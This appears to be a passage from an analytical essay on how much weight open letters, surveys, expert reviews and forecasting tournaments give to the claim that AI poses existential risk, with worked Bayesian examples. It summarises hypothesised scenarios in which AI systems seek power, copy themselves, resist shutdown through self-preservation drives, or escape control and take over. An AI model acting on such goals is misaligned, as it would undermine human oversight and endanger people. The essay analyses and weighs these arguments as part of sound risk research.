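Suppose that 1,500 people, each 70% reliable, read the argument, and that all who endorse it sign a list. About 1,050 should sign if the argument is sound and about 450 if it isn't, so a list of 1,000 names suggests that it is sound. With 4,000 readers, the expected numbers are about 2,800 and 1,200, so the same list suggests that the argument is unsound. The list favours soundness only if fewer than 2,000 people read the argument. An organiser who wants 1,000 names can get them either way, by approaching about 1,430 people if the argument is sound or 3,330 if it isn't.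 Someone who sees only the finished list can't tell which happened.

This treats every missing name as a rejection, although many people who accept an argument never sign anything. If only half of endorsers sign, 35% of readers will sign when the argument is sound and 15% when it is unsound. The dividing line then drops from 50% of readers to about 24%, so 1,000 names from 4,000 readers, or 25%, now suggest that the argument is sound. If 60% of endorsers sign, the line is at 29% and the same list suggests that the argument is unsound. Interpreting the list therefore requires knowing what share of endorsers sign as well as how many people had the chance to.

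Selection can also happen before anyone writes a letter. People who find the argument convincing are more likely to take jobs in AI safety or join a company that talks about the risk. If everyone who rejected the argument left a field, those who remained would agree whether or not the argument was sound. Surveys that sample people on both sides avoid some of these problems.

### What people signed

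The signatories of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They did not endorse any estimate of how likely extinction is or any policy for preventing it. The organisers verified signatures and published only names that met their standard, which produced a list of several hundred notable people. The list doesn't show how many notable people the organisers approached or how many declined.

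In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organised a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, it had more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. Someone who considers a catastrophe unlikely could still sign because she thinks developers should have to prove safety first, and someone who accepts the risk claim could refuse because he thinks a ban would fail. The signatories are also a tiny share of the public.

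"Pacing the Frontier", which employees of leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026, is unusual because there are figures for how many people could have signed it. A copy of the list from that day, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), counted 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gave 1,224 a day later, and the programmer Simon Willison gave 1,324 in early August. Mowshowitz also reproduced figures from Andrew Trask, who compared the names with the companies' headcounts on LinkedIn.

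| Company | Signatories | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

If 70% of these employees accept the concern behind the letter, about 6% of those who accept it signed. If only 30% accept it, about 14% of them signed. Both signing rates are believable, so the total number of signatures is almost no evidence of how many employees accept the concern. The headcounts presumably include many people in sales or administration who never considered the question. Mowshowitz thinks that the organisers concentrated on senior staff and that far more than 4% of the best-known people signed, but nobody has a figure for that group. Anthropic's employees were five times as likely to sign as Google's, although both could read the same public arguments.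 Perhaps more worried people had chosen to work at Anthropic, or the letter circulated more widely there.

The signatories stated that there is "a real risk" of AI development accelerating beyond human ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing that development, but did not ask anyone to slow down now. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the signatories disagree with each other. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race", while his colleague Dean Ball wrote that he didn't know whether or when it might be necessary to slow down. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the phrase "emerging risks" lets the public think of current hacking incidents while signatories think of human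 extinction. Mowshowitz agrees that the ambiguity is deliberate but considers it wise, because it lets people sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. The ambiguity also makes each signature weaker evidence of what the signatory believes.

The later letter from 400 scientists also supports a policy, an international AI regulator. On 3 September 2026 the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws issued a warning. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) described recent reports of AI agents hacking companies as a warning shot. Those reports may be evidence, but the sponsors' agreement adds very little, because anyone who knew that the sponsors had written laws against the danger could have predicted that they would call it serious.

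### Signatures that cost something or came as a surprise

Someone who values open letters can reply that some signatures are less predictable. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), current and former employees of AI companies wrote that confidentiality agreements blocked them from voicing their concerns. The Hill counted 13 signatories from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous. People in that position could lose money, friends or a career, so those who sign are probably more convinced than people who sign a petition without such risks.

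Suppose that signing a letter has drawbacks for the signer, so people would sign with probability 20% if the argument behind it were sound and 2% if it were not. Each signature then has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of the argument, compared with 7/3 when signing has no drawbacks and everyone who endorses the argument signs. Each missing name has a likelihood ratio of only 98/80 against the argument, so it takes more than eleven missing names to cancel one signature, compared with one when every endorser signs. A short list can therefore be stronger evidence than a long one. However, the 13 employees were complaining mainly about secrecy and weak oversight, so their signatures are less direct evidence for the risk claim.

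Employees took a much smaller risk by signing "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Nearly a quarter of the first signatories still withheld their names, perhaps because some expected trouble. The letter describes competitive pressure that keeps any one company from slowing down alone. An executive who dislikes that pressure might welcome limits on his own industry because they would bind his rivals too.

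Dean Ball looks like a better example of a surprising signatory, because he had objected to the superintelligence statement in 2025. But he could have signed the 2026 request even if stronger evidence had not changed his mind, because he had rejected a ban and the request was to prepare tools that governments might never use. He had also gone to work for OpenAI. His signature shows that someone who opposes a ban can support preparation, which is some evidence about the policy but much less about the risk.

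Surprising names can also mislead readers if someone picks them out afterwards. Suppose 1,000 sceptics could sign a letter, and each would do so with probability 10% if the argument were sound and 1% if it were not. About 100 would sign if the argument were sound, and about 10 if it were not. A newspaper could write an impressive article about ten sceptics who changed their minds, even though about ten would be expected to sign if the argument were unsound. If a reader had instead chosen one sceptic beforehand, and that person had signed, the signature would have multiplied the odds that the argument was sound by 10.

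## Whether people worried about AI rely on the same arguments

In the running example, ten endorsements of one argument take a reader from 20% to just under 50%, and further endorsements barely move her because everyone is judging the same evidence. Suppose instead that five of the ten people endorse that argument and five endorse another that is equally good, with evidence that is independent of the first argument's once the truth is fixed. Each set of five endorsements has a likelihood ratio of about 3.8. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 14.4, which takes her from 20% to 78%. Further endorsements of these two arguments could not take her above 80%, but a third argument of this kind would raise that limit to 94%.

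The strongest case for giving agreement about AI more weight than the shared-evidence model allows is that people may worry for different reasons. One person may worry because of how neural networks learn, another because of how companies compete, and another because of something she saw at work. If their evidence is separate, a flaw in one person's reason doesn't weaken the others.

However, the 78% depends on the assumption that nobody has judged the argument they don't rely on. Suppose instead that all ten people considered both arguments, and each accepted one and rejected the other. Five people then accept each argument and five reject it, so the reader should go back to 20%, even though all ten accept the risk claim. She needs to know which arguments the endorsers reject as well as which ones they accept.

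### The reasons that well-known endorsers give

Hinton explained his worries to MIT Technology Review in May 2023, just after he left Google. He said the human brain has about 100 trillion connections and large language models had a trillion at most, yet OpenAI's GPT-4 held far more knowledge than any one person. He thought such systems might therefore have a better way of learning than brains do. Copies of a digital model can also share whatever one of them learns. He expected that systems able to set their own subgoals would try to get more energy and copy themselves. He also feared that leaders such as Vladimir Putin would use AI as a weapon.

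Bengio's essay "How Rogue AIs May Arise", from the same month, starts with two hypotheses. The first is that machines can reach human-level intelligence, because brains are biological machines. The second is that a computer that learned as well as a person would surpass people, because of advantages such as larger memory and faster communication. He describes several ways such a system could become dangerous. For example, someone could order it to do harm, or it could adopt a harmful goal as a means to a harmless one.

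In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares stress that companies grow AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece. They argue that nobody knows how to choose the goals such a system ends up with, and that a system far more capable than people would pursue strange goals of its own, using the resources people need to live.

| Premise | Hinton | Bengio | Yudkowsky and Soares |
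|---|---|---|---|
| AI can become much more capable than people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody yet knows how to ensure that it does what people want | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Many goals give it a reason to gain resources or control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People could cause a catastrophe by misusing it | Yes | Yes | Not needed |

The three premises that appear in every column are close to the steps of the argument our reader met at the start, but two people can share a premise and have different evidence for it. Hinton's comparison of brains with digital models comes from decades of work on both. It gives someone who doubts that machines will overtake people a reason to think they will, which an account of how training goes wrong would not.

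Cappelen and Goldstein's *AI Survival Stories* organises the debate around two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Hinton's comparison mainly supports the first, so it adds little for a reader who already accepts that premise but is unsure about the second.

Hinton and Bengio have also started to argue jointly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has more than twenty authors, including Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Joint authors have usually discussed and revised the reasoning together, so a reader who has judged the paper should treat it as one argument with many endorsers and can't assume that the endorsers judged it separately.

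Some researchers reach a similar conclusion without the recurring premises. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a sudden takeover with a series of smaller, connected disruptions that gradually push society past critical thresholds. No system in the second scenario has to outsmart humanity or seek power. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that discussions of existential risk should include less powerful systems, even those that existed at the time. These papers are the best examples of separate support, because their premises could be true even if machines never became much more capable than people. But they support a somewhat different claim. Someone convinced only by Kasirzadeh's scenario could accept that AI poses a serious risk and still think that the standard argument fails.

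A few people held the concern before the present community existed. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, quote the novelist Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines might one day hold supremacy over the world, and Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that intelligent machines would eventually "take control". Butler and Turing could not have copied Hinton or Yudkowsky, but they had not seen a modern AI system either, so their evidence is an early judgment of the general idea that more capable machines would end up in charge. Later writers could also have taken the idea from them.

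### Different arguments that share a premise

*List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, a wiki page by the research group AI Impacts, sets out ten arguments and, for most of them, names people who probably accept them. It lists Yudkowsky, Christiano and the philosopher Nick Bostrom under an argument about competent agents with the wrong goals. It lists the computer scientist Stuart Russell under the "second species" argument, that humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, so AI with superior abilities would dominate humans. Bengio and Anthropic's Dario Amodei appear under an argument about AI speeding up the invention of destructive technologies.

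AI Impacts cautions that the arguments, though they look varied, often don't use independent evidence or lead to independent scenarios, and that some describe the same path to the same catastrophe in different terms. It is also uncertain who accepts which argument. Nathan Young, one of the contributors, gives each named person an 80% chance of accepting the argument they are listed under. If those chances were independent, the chance that all four people listed under an argument accept it would be only 41%.

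The last of the ten arguments is that the experts best placed to judge often give substantial probability to an AI catastrophe. If that argument persuaded someone, their agreement adds little evidence for a reader who has already counted the experts, as with Mark Beall's signature.

Arguments that describe different catastrophes can still depend on the same premise. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI will become much more capable than people, and that if it does, there are several independent routes to catastrophe, each with a probability of 40%. With one route, the chance of catastrophe is 24%. With two it is 38%, and with ten it is almost 60%. More routes can't raise it above 60%, because they all require the shared premise to be true. Ten routes that each had a 24% chance and shared no premise would give a 94% chance of catastrophe.

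So adding a new route to the standard list, such as a new way for a very capable system to escape control, may raise the probability less than it seems. A route that doesn't need the shared premise, like Kasirzadeh's, can raise it much more if the route is plausible in itself.

### Which arguments experts know

Public figures choose what to say and when, so surveys may better show what AI researchers in general have considered. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people with experience or publications in machine learning, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading conference. He received 111 responses, about 10%. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth worked in AI safety.

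Field asked respondents how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. The most important for the standard argument is instrumental convergence (third row of the table above), the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Among all respondents, 63% had at most heard of the term, and 21% knew the idea well or fairly well. 33% had at most heard of the AI alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI systems pursue what people value.

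Yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many of them held a version of the concern without knowing one of its central ideas by name. Some may have known the idea under another name, since 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Others may have had different reasons or relied on colleagues' judgment, and the survey doesn't distinguish these groups.

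The statement that 77% accepted is also weaker than the risk claim. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. A person can consistently think a risk is exaggerated and still want researchers to monitor it, but it would be a mistake to count these respondents as endorsing the risk claim.

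People who knew the ideas tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it. If so, the sceptics' views are little evidence about the standard argument, because they haven't judged it. But being worried could also lead people to read about AI safety in the first place.

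Field also ran a small experiment. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and asked about their beliefs before and after. The readings produced no clear change, but only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per reading, and a brief passage teaches people little.

His comparison between professions depends on even fewer people. Every average he gives for safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven answered those questions. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, so they may well have learned the arguments from the same teachers.

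In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests in long interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. They found 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, and the models sorted the causal arguments behind them into 32 mechanisms. The most common, in which a misaligned superintelligence displaces humanity, occurred in 14 chains of reasoning from 12 speakers. Ten speakers argued that powerful technology outpaces human wisdom and oversight, ten that self-improving AI escapes control, and nine that AI advances faster than safety work. Seven worried that a few governments or companies would use AI to rule everyone else.

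No single argument dominates this list, which is some evidence that endorsers have different reasons. The number 32 is weaker evidence, because it depends on how finely the models divided similar stories. A misaligned superintelligence and a self-improving system that escapes control could easily be two descriptions of the same story. The models also had to fill gaps, because 76% of all conclusions in the podcasts relied on at least one premise the speaker never stated.

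The comparison with optimistic guests is more informative. Factual claims made up about 39% of the premises on the two sides but only 19% of the basic points of disagreement. About two thirds of those disagreements concerned causes or forecasts. This is consistent with the two sides accepting the same facts but interpreting them differently. It is weaker evidence about how similar the pessimists' arguments are to each other, because they could share most of the facts and still emphasise different ones.

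### What people inside AI companies could know

An employee who works with an unreleased system may have evidence that no outsider can check. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven at leading AI companies and four who had left them. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected companies to increasingly reserve systems that are good at coding or research for themselves or governments. If that happens, staff will see more that the public doesn't.

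One former employee, explaining why company researchers take rapid progress more seriously than academics do, described watching the systems improve year after year while successive arguments that they would stall proved false. None of the interviewees cited secret results as a reason. Outsiders can learn much of the history this employee described, but an insider may have a more accurate sense of how fast the changes came.

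Suppose a reader is already sure that the public argument favours the risk claim, so her credence is at its ceiling of 50%. An insider also has private evidence, which has an 80% chance of favouring the claim if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. He endorses the claim 95% of the time if the private evidence favours it, and 60% of the time if it doesn't, because the public argument often convinces people anyway. His endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 88/67 and raises her credence only to 57%, whereas his rejection should lower it to 27%. An insider who stops worrying after seeing unpublished results is therefore much more informative than one who keeps worrying, as long as he isn't just following his employer.

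More endorsements from people at the same company could eventually convince her that the private evidence favours the claim, which would raise her confidence in it to 80%. As with the earlier ceiling, further endorsements would not take her past 80%, because colleagues who look at the same internal results share their evidence.

Private evidence can also become public. Several interviewees relied on measurements from METR, a nonprofit that estimates the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Some described systems that could do software tasks of one or two hours. METR has since put the figure at at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it evaluated in March 2026. A reader who has accounted for those results should no longer give employees extra credit for having expected them to matter. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic also helped write an argument about automated research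 in the paper by Chan and colleagues, so she can judge that argument for herself.

Company employees also share influences that have little to do with evidence. According to Field and colleagues, all the interviewees at leading companies said that they regularly discussed AI improving itself and that their employers encouraged this. Some said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for these companies. More sceptical interviewees said that companies answer to investors and so have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do. That interest gives staff a motive to accept the premise that AI will become very powerful, but no obvious motive to accept the premise that it will escape control.

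Academics are under pressure too. One interviewee said that a researcher who raises such scenarios at a university risks looking like a crackpot, and another said that academics fear losing funding. These pressures make their doubts correlated, so agreement among sceptical professors can provide only limited evidence, however many of them agree. The same is true of worried engineers.

These interviews are better for finding explanations than for measuring how common they are. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of them came through personal connections or recommendations from other participants.

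### How many independent opinions ten people are worth

Overlap is a matter of degree, and it can be expressed simply when people give numerical estimates. Clemen and Winkler (1985) show in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, *n* people estimate the same quantity, their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two people have the same correlation *r*, which is 0 if one person's error reveals nothing about another's and 1 if everyone always makes the same error.

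If the error of a single estimate has variance *v*, the average of *n* independent estimates has an error with variance *v*/*n*. With correlation *r*, the variance of the average is

*v* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

The *n* estimates are therefore worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. For any positive *r*, this number can never exceed 1/*r*, however many people take part.

| Correlation between errors | 10 people are worth | 100 people are worth | Limit |
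|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Even a weak correlation matters when the group is large. At a correlation of 0.05, a hundred people's opinions provide less evidence than seventeen independent ones. If the reader is herself one of ten people and the correlation is 0.5, the other nine together add the equivalent of only 0.8 of an independent opinion to her own.

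The formula also shows how much an outsider can add. Suppose the errors of ten AI safety researchers have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, but only 0.1 with the errors of an equally accurate outsider. Adding ten more safety researchers would raise the group's worth from 1.8 to 1.9 independent estimates, and no number of them could raise it above 2. Adding the one outsider instead would raise it to 2.5, if the reader gives her estimate the right weight.

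Nobody knows the correct value of *r* for people who assess AI risk. One could estimate it for weather forecasters by checking how often their past forecasts were wrong together, but there are no AI catastrophe outcomes to check estimates against. People's similar estimates could come from a shared error or from everyone being about right. The formula measures the precision of an average, not the probability that the risk claim is true. It is most useful for checking intuitions. For example, a reader who treats a hundred signatories as twenty independent opinions is assuming a correlation of only about 0.04, which seems low for people who cite the same books and attend the same conferences.

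A source from another discipline can look more independent than it is. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses an economic model to estimate how much society should pay to avoid an AI catastrophe, but its risk scenarios are rough guesses fitted to estimates that people such as Hinton, Christiano and Yudkowsky had already published. Anyone who counted the model's risk figures alongside those experts' estimates would be counting the same estimates twice.

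### When the reasons change but the conclusion stays

Having many arguments for one conclusion can also be a bad sign. AI researcher Richard Ngo attended a conference in 2019 and was surprised by how varied people's reasons for working on AI safety were. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), he listed six arguments and said that a person could believe any one of them without the others:

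1. A superintelligent system that maximises almost any goal would seize control.
2. Nobody knows how to make an agent try to do what its designers intend.
3. Ordinary economic competition would gradually hand power to AI systems that don't share human values.
4. No person or institution is safe enough to trust with the power that AI would bring.
5. People could misuse AI or create vulnerabilities with it.
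6. AI will have very large effects, so it is worth trying to steer them. (A stronger version holds that humans would become the second most intelligent species and lose control of their future.)

Ngo accepted that more arguments usually make a statement more likely to be true. But he thought their quality mattered much more than their quantity, and he considered the variety of arguments weak evidence against their quality. He wrote that when people in a field keep their conclusion while their reasons change, it is "a warning sign for motivated cognition", because they may be looking for reasons to believe what they already want to believe.

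He also gave an innocent explanation, which he credited to his colleague Beth Barnes. A complicated new technology can be dangerous in several ways, and early critics will naturally notice different ones. Before anyone had built nuclear weapons, for example, a person could have worried that governments would use them deliberately, or that they would go off by accident, destabilise politics, or start a far larger chain reaction than expected. The last fear proved unfounded, but the general concern was still reasonable.

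Some evidence suggests that people's reasons for worrying about AI have changed. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) compares later work with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which focused on a misaligned system and a sudden jump in capability. Christiano and others still worried about misalignment but no longer relied on a sudden jump, while some people turned to misuse or war between great powers. Adamczewski thought it would help to find out which arguments actually motivated people.

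The following year, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed AI safety and governance researchers on a related question. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), they contacted 135 researchers in August 2020, and 75 responded. Respondents had to suppose that an AI catastrophe had occurred and divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". The scenarios were a sudden takeover by one hostile system, a takeover by many influence-seeking systems, a gradual loss of control to systems with easily measured goals, war, and misuse. The median for each scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. Individual answers differed widely, and 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to each of at least three scenarios.

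Those low figures resemble the case in which endorsers reject each other's arguments, but a low figure isn't a rejection, since six equally likely options would each get less than 17%. Respondents agreed more at a general level. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios in which misaligned systems take control, and these scenarios rely on much the same premises about capability and goals.

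The same survey found that 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the sudden takeover since their first year in the field. The probabilities had to add up to 100%, so anyone who became more worried about war had to lower something else. The drop therefore doesn't prove that respondents kept the conclusion after losing the argument. A better test would be whether people became less worried overall when the argument that first convinced them came to seem weaker, which the survey didn't measure.

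In 80,000 Hours' *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel, an Oxford researcher, supported the growth of AI safety research but said he wanted the arguments to be much better analysed before he urged people in other good careers to switch. This is what one would hope to see if people were adjusting their confidence to the arguments, but one person's caution doesn't show that the rest of the field does the same.

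In the comments on Ngo's list, an early advocate of AI safety objected to his suspicion. The advocate said that many of the supposedly new arguments had appeared in the early discussions, but people had written them up less clearly than the argument about maximisers. Ngo replied that he meant the field as a whole. Newcomers might have joined because of the original arguments and then found better ones, or the original supporters might have changed their minds. He thought either shift would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. Another commenter answered that some shift like this happens in any field, so it should count against AI safety only if it is larger than one would expect in an important field.

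Most of this dispute can be settled by asking whether such changes are more common when the conclusion is false than when it is true. Suppose the reasons in a field shift this much with probability 60% if its main claim is true and 75% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8, which would lower our reader's confidence in the claim from 40% to 35%. If the two probabilities are equal, the shift has no direct bearing on the claim. But Ngo is right that someone who once found the original arguments exceptionally strong, and now finds them merely good, should lose some confidence even if every important field goes through a similar shift.

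In a note later added to the forum version of *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, Ngo wrote that he no longer considered the fourth argument a problem of AI safety. He now regarded the first three arguments and the stronger version of the sixth as facets of one core argument, the second species argument. If he is right, endorsers who seemed to have four separate reasons were judging only one, so their agreement can add less evidence than his original list suggested. But this also somewhat weakens the suspicion of motivated reasoning, because people who moved between those four arguments changed their reasons much less than he first thought.

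## How reliably people judge the argument for AI risk

An endorsement is better evidence when it comes from a better judge. The readers in the running example matched the ideal reading 70% of the time, but nobody has measured how often real readers do. One endorsement multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by 9 if the figure is 90%, but by only 1.5 if it is 60%. At 60%, five or six readers would all have to endorse the argument to provide about as much evidence as one reader at 90%.

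### What a split shows about the readers

We don't know the correct verdict on the argument, but disagreement gives some evidence of how reliably people judge it. When two people reach opposite verdicts on the same argument, one of them has misjudged it. Suppose that 60% of a large group accept the argument and 40% reject it, and that all of them are equally reliable and make mistakes independently. Then either 60% or 40% of them judged it correctly. If they do better than chance, the correct share is 60%, and each verdict has a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5.

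A group of such readers can still be very informative. If 100 readers who are each 60% reliable split 60 to 40, each vote in the twenty-vote margin multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 1.5, which multiplies them by more than 3,000 in total. The majority view would practically settle what the argument supports, although any one reader would be a poor guide to it. Small groups are much less informative. Ten such readers will split 6 to 4 in favour of a sound argument 25% of the time, but ten people tossing coins will produce the same split 21% of the time.

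The inference goes wrong if readers differ in skill. For example, if a quarter of them are 90% reliable and the rest are guessing, the group would still split 60 to 40, but the skilled readers would split 90 to 10. An endorsement from a skilled reader would then be much stronger evidence than the group's split suggests, while one from a guesser would be no evidence at all.

Counting how many readers agree also misleads if the readers share a bias. Suppose 60 of 100 readers learned about AI from teachers who accept the argument, the other 40 learned from teachers who reject it, and everyone agrees with their teachers. The split then depends only on who was in the group. A shared source can also produce close agreement. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered one survey question.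 Kauk warns that the answers are "not independent judgments", because they probably reflect the models' training data, which includes published polls of experts.

Finally, the calculation assumes that people accept unsound arguments as rarely as they reject sound ones. Cautious readers might accept 60% of sound arguments and 10% of unsound ones, so each acceptance would have a likelihood ratio of 6. Credulous readers might accept 60% of sound arguments and 55% of unsound ones, for a ratio of about 1.1. Both groups would split 60 to 40 on a sound argument. To tell the groups apart, someone would have to show them a similar argument with a known flaw and count how many accepted it.

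### Twelve reviews of one report

Most people who endorse the argument have read different things, so their verdicts are hard to compare. The best basis for comparison is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report that Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, drafted in 2021. It divides the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070. Each premise's probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith's estimate was about 5%. He raised it to more than 10% a year later, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report.

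Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, AI safety researchers and others to review the draft and give their own probabilities. By July 2023 Carlsmith had published twelve of the reviews. A thirteenth reviewer, an economist, declined to make the review public. The twelve overall estimates range from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares. The median is just under 3%.

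To infer reliability from these numbers, one first has to decide how high a probability of catastrophe counts as endorsing the argument. If the threshold is Carlsmith's original 5%, five of the twelve reviewers endorse it and seven do not, which suggests that they are about 58% reliable. Lowering the threshold to 1% reverses the majority, with eight endorsing the argument and four not, while raising it to 10% leaves four endorsing it and eight not.

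### The superforecasters' assessment

Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. Good Judgment, a company that organises them, had 21 review the report in almost the same way. They worked alone in September 2022, and their median overall estimate was 0.3%. Most estimates were below 1%, though one was 15% and another was an ambiguous "20% or around 0%". The ten whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts had a median of about 0.15%, so the experts were no more worried than the group as a whole.

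The superforecasters then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined in (Carlsmith 2023, *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*). By the final round, in May 2023, the median was 1%. The table compares the medians from that round with Carlsmith's original figures and those of two reviewers, Ben Garfinkel and the forecaster Eli Lifland.

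| Premise | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Lifland | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation | 65% | 30% | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 15% | 75% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 90% | 25% |
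| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 30% | 80% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 0.4% | 30% | 1% |

Lifland's overall estimate is about 74 times Garfinkel's, but their largest difference on any single premise is a factor of five, on whether alignment is hard. A critic looking for one serious mistake by either of them might find only a series of debatable judgments that all lean the same way.

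Carlsmith's disagreement with the superforecasters is more concentrated. They were more confident than he was in each of the first three premises. Multiplying those premises gives 42% for them and 21% for him. The last three give 0.5% for them and 25% for him. So they mostly accepted that people will build powerful AI and have trouble aligning it, but they doubted that its failures would grow into a permanent loss of human control. (The product of their medians is 0.2%, not 1%, because the median of several products need not equal the product of several medians.)

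Carlsmith points out that the sixth and last premise is partly a matter of ethics. Someone who thinks AI systems might make good use of the future could accept the first five premises and reject the sixth. But even without the sixth premise, the product of the superforecasters' median estimates is about a tenth of the product of Carlsmith's estimates.

These numbers may also depend on the report's format. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares agrees that the risk is at least 5% but thinks the figure is much too low, and in his review he wanted the report to multiply the probabilities of the steps needed for survival instead of those needed for catastrophe. Lifland similarly argues in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that asking whether people will avoid a catastrophe, instead of whether they will reach a state where one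 is very unlikely, may push everyone's estimates down. The answers of one reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, fit this suspicion, since his six probabilities multiply to 44% but his overall estimate was 65%. If the format has this effect, all the readers share an error that can't be detected by comparing their estimates.

Wording also mattered. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that the systems in Carlsmith's first premise will be feasible by 2070, but only a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist by then. Carlsmith notes that the two definitions differ but questions whether they differ enough to explain the gap.

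He lowered his own estimate only somewhat, because most of the superforecasters' written arguments hadn't changed his view and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people are less worried than he is. But he suggests that much of the dispute is over how to weigh each consideration, which may be where good forecasters have the greatest advantage. If so, their estimates could contain information that isn't in their written arguments.

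### Whether arguing brought people together

If people disagree only because they haven't heard each other's reasons, sharing them should bring their views closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, tried this twice early in the current debate about AI risk.

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the first attempt, in 2022. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast various catastrophes. They had incentives to be accurate and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts. At the end, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers had expected the two groups to converge, but in most categories of risk they did not.

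The strength of this evidence depends on how hard the participants tried. One participant commented under Carlsmith's post that "barely any arguing happened", at least in their subgroup, and that most superforecasters did not engage with the arguments in any depth.

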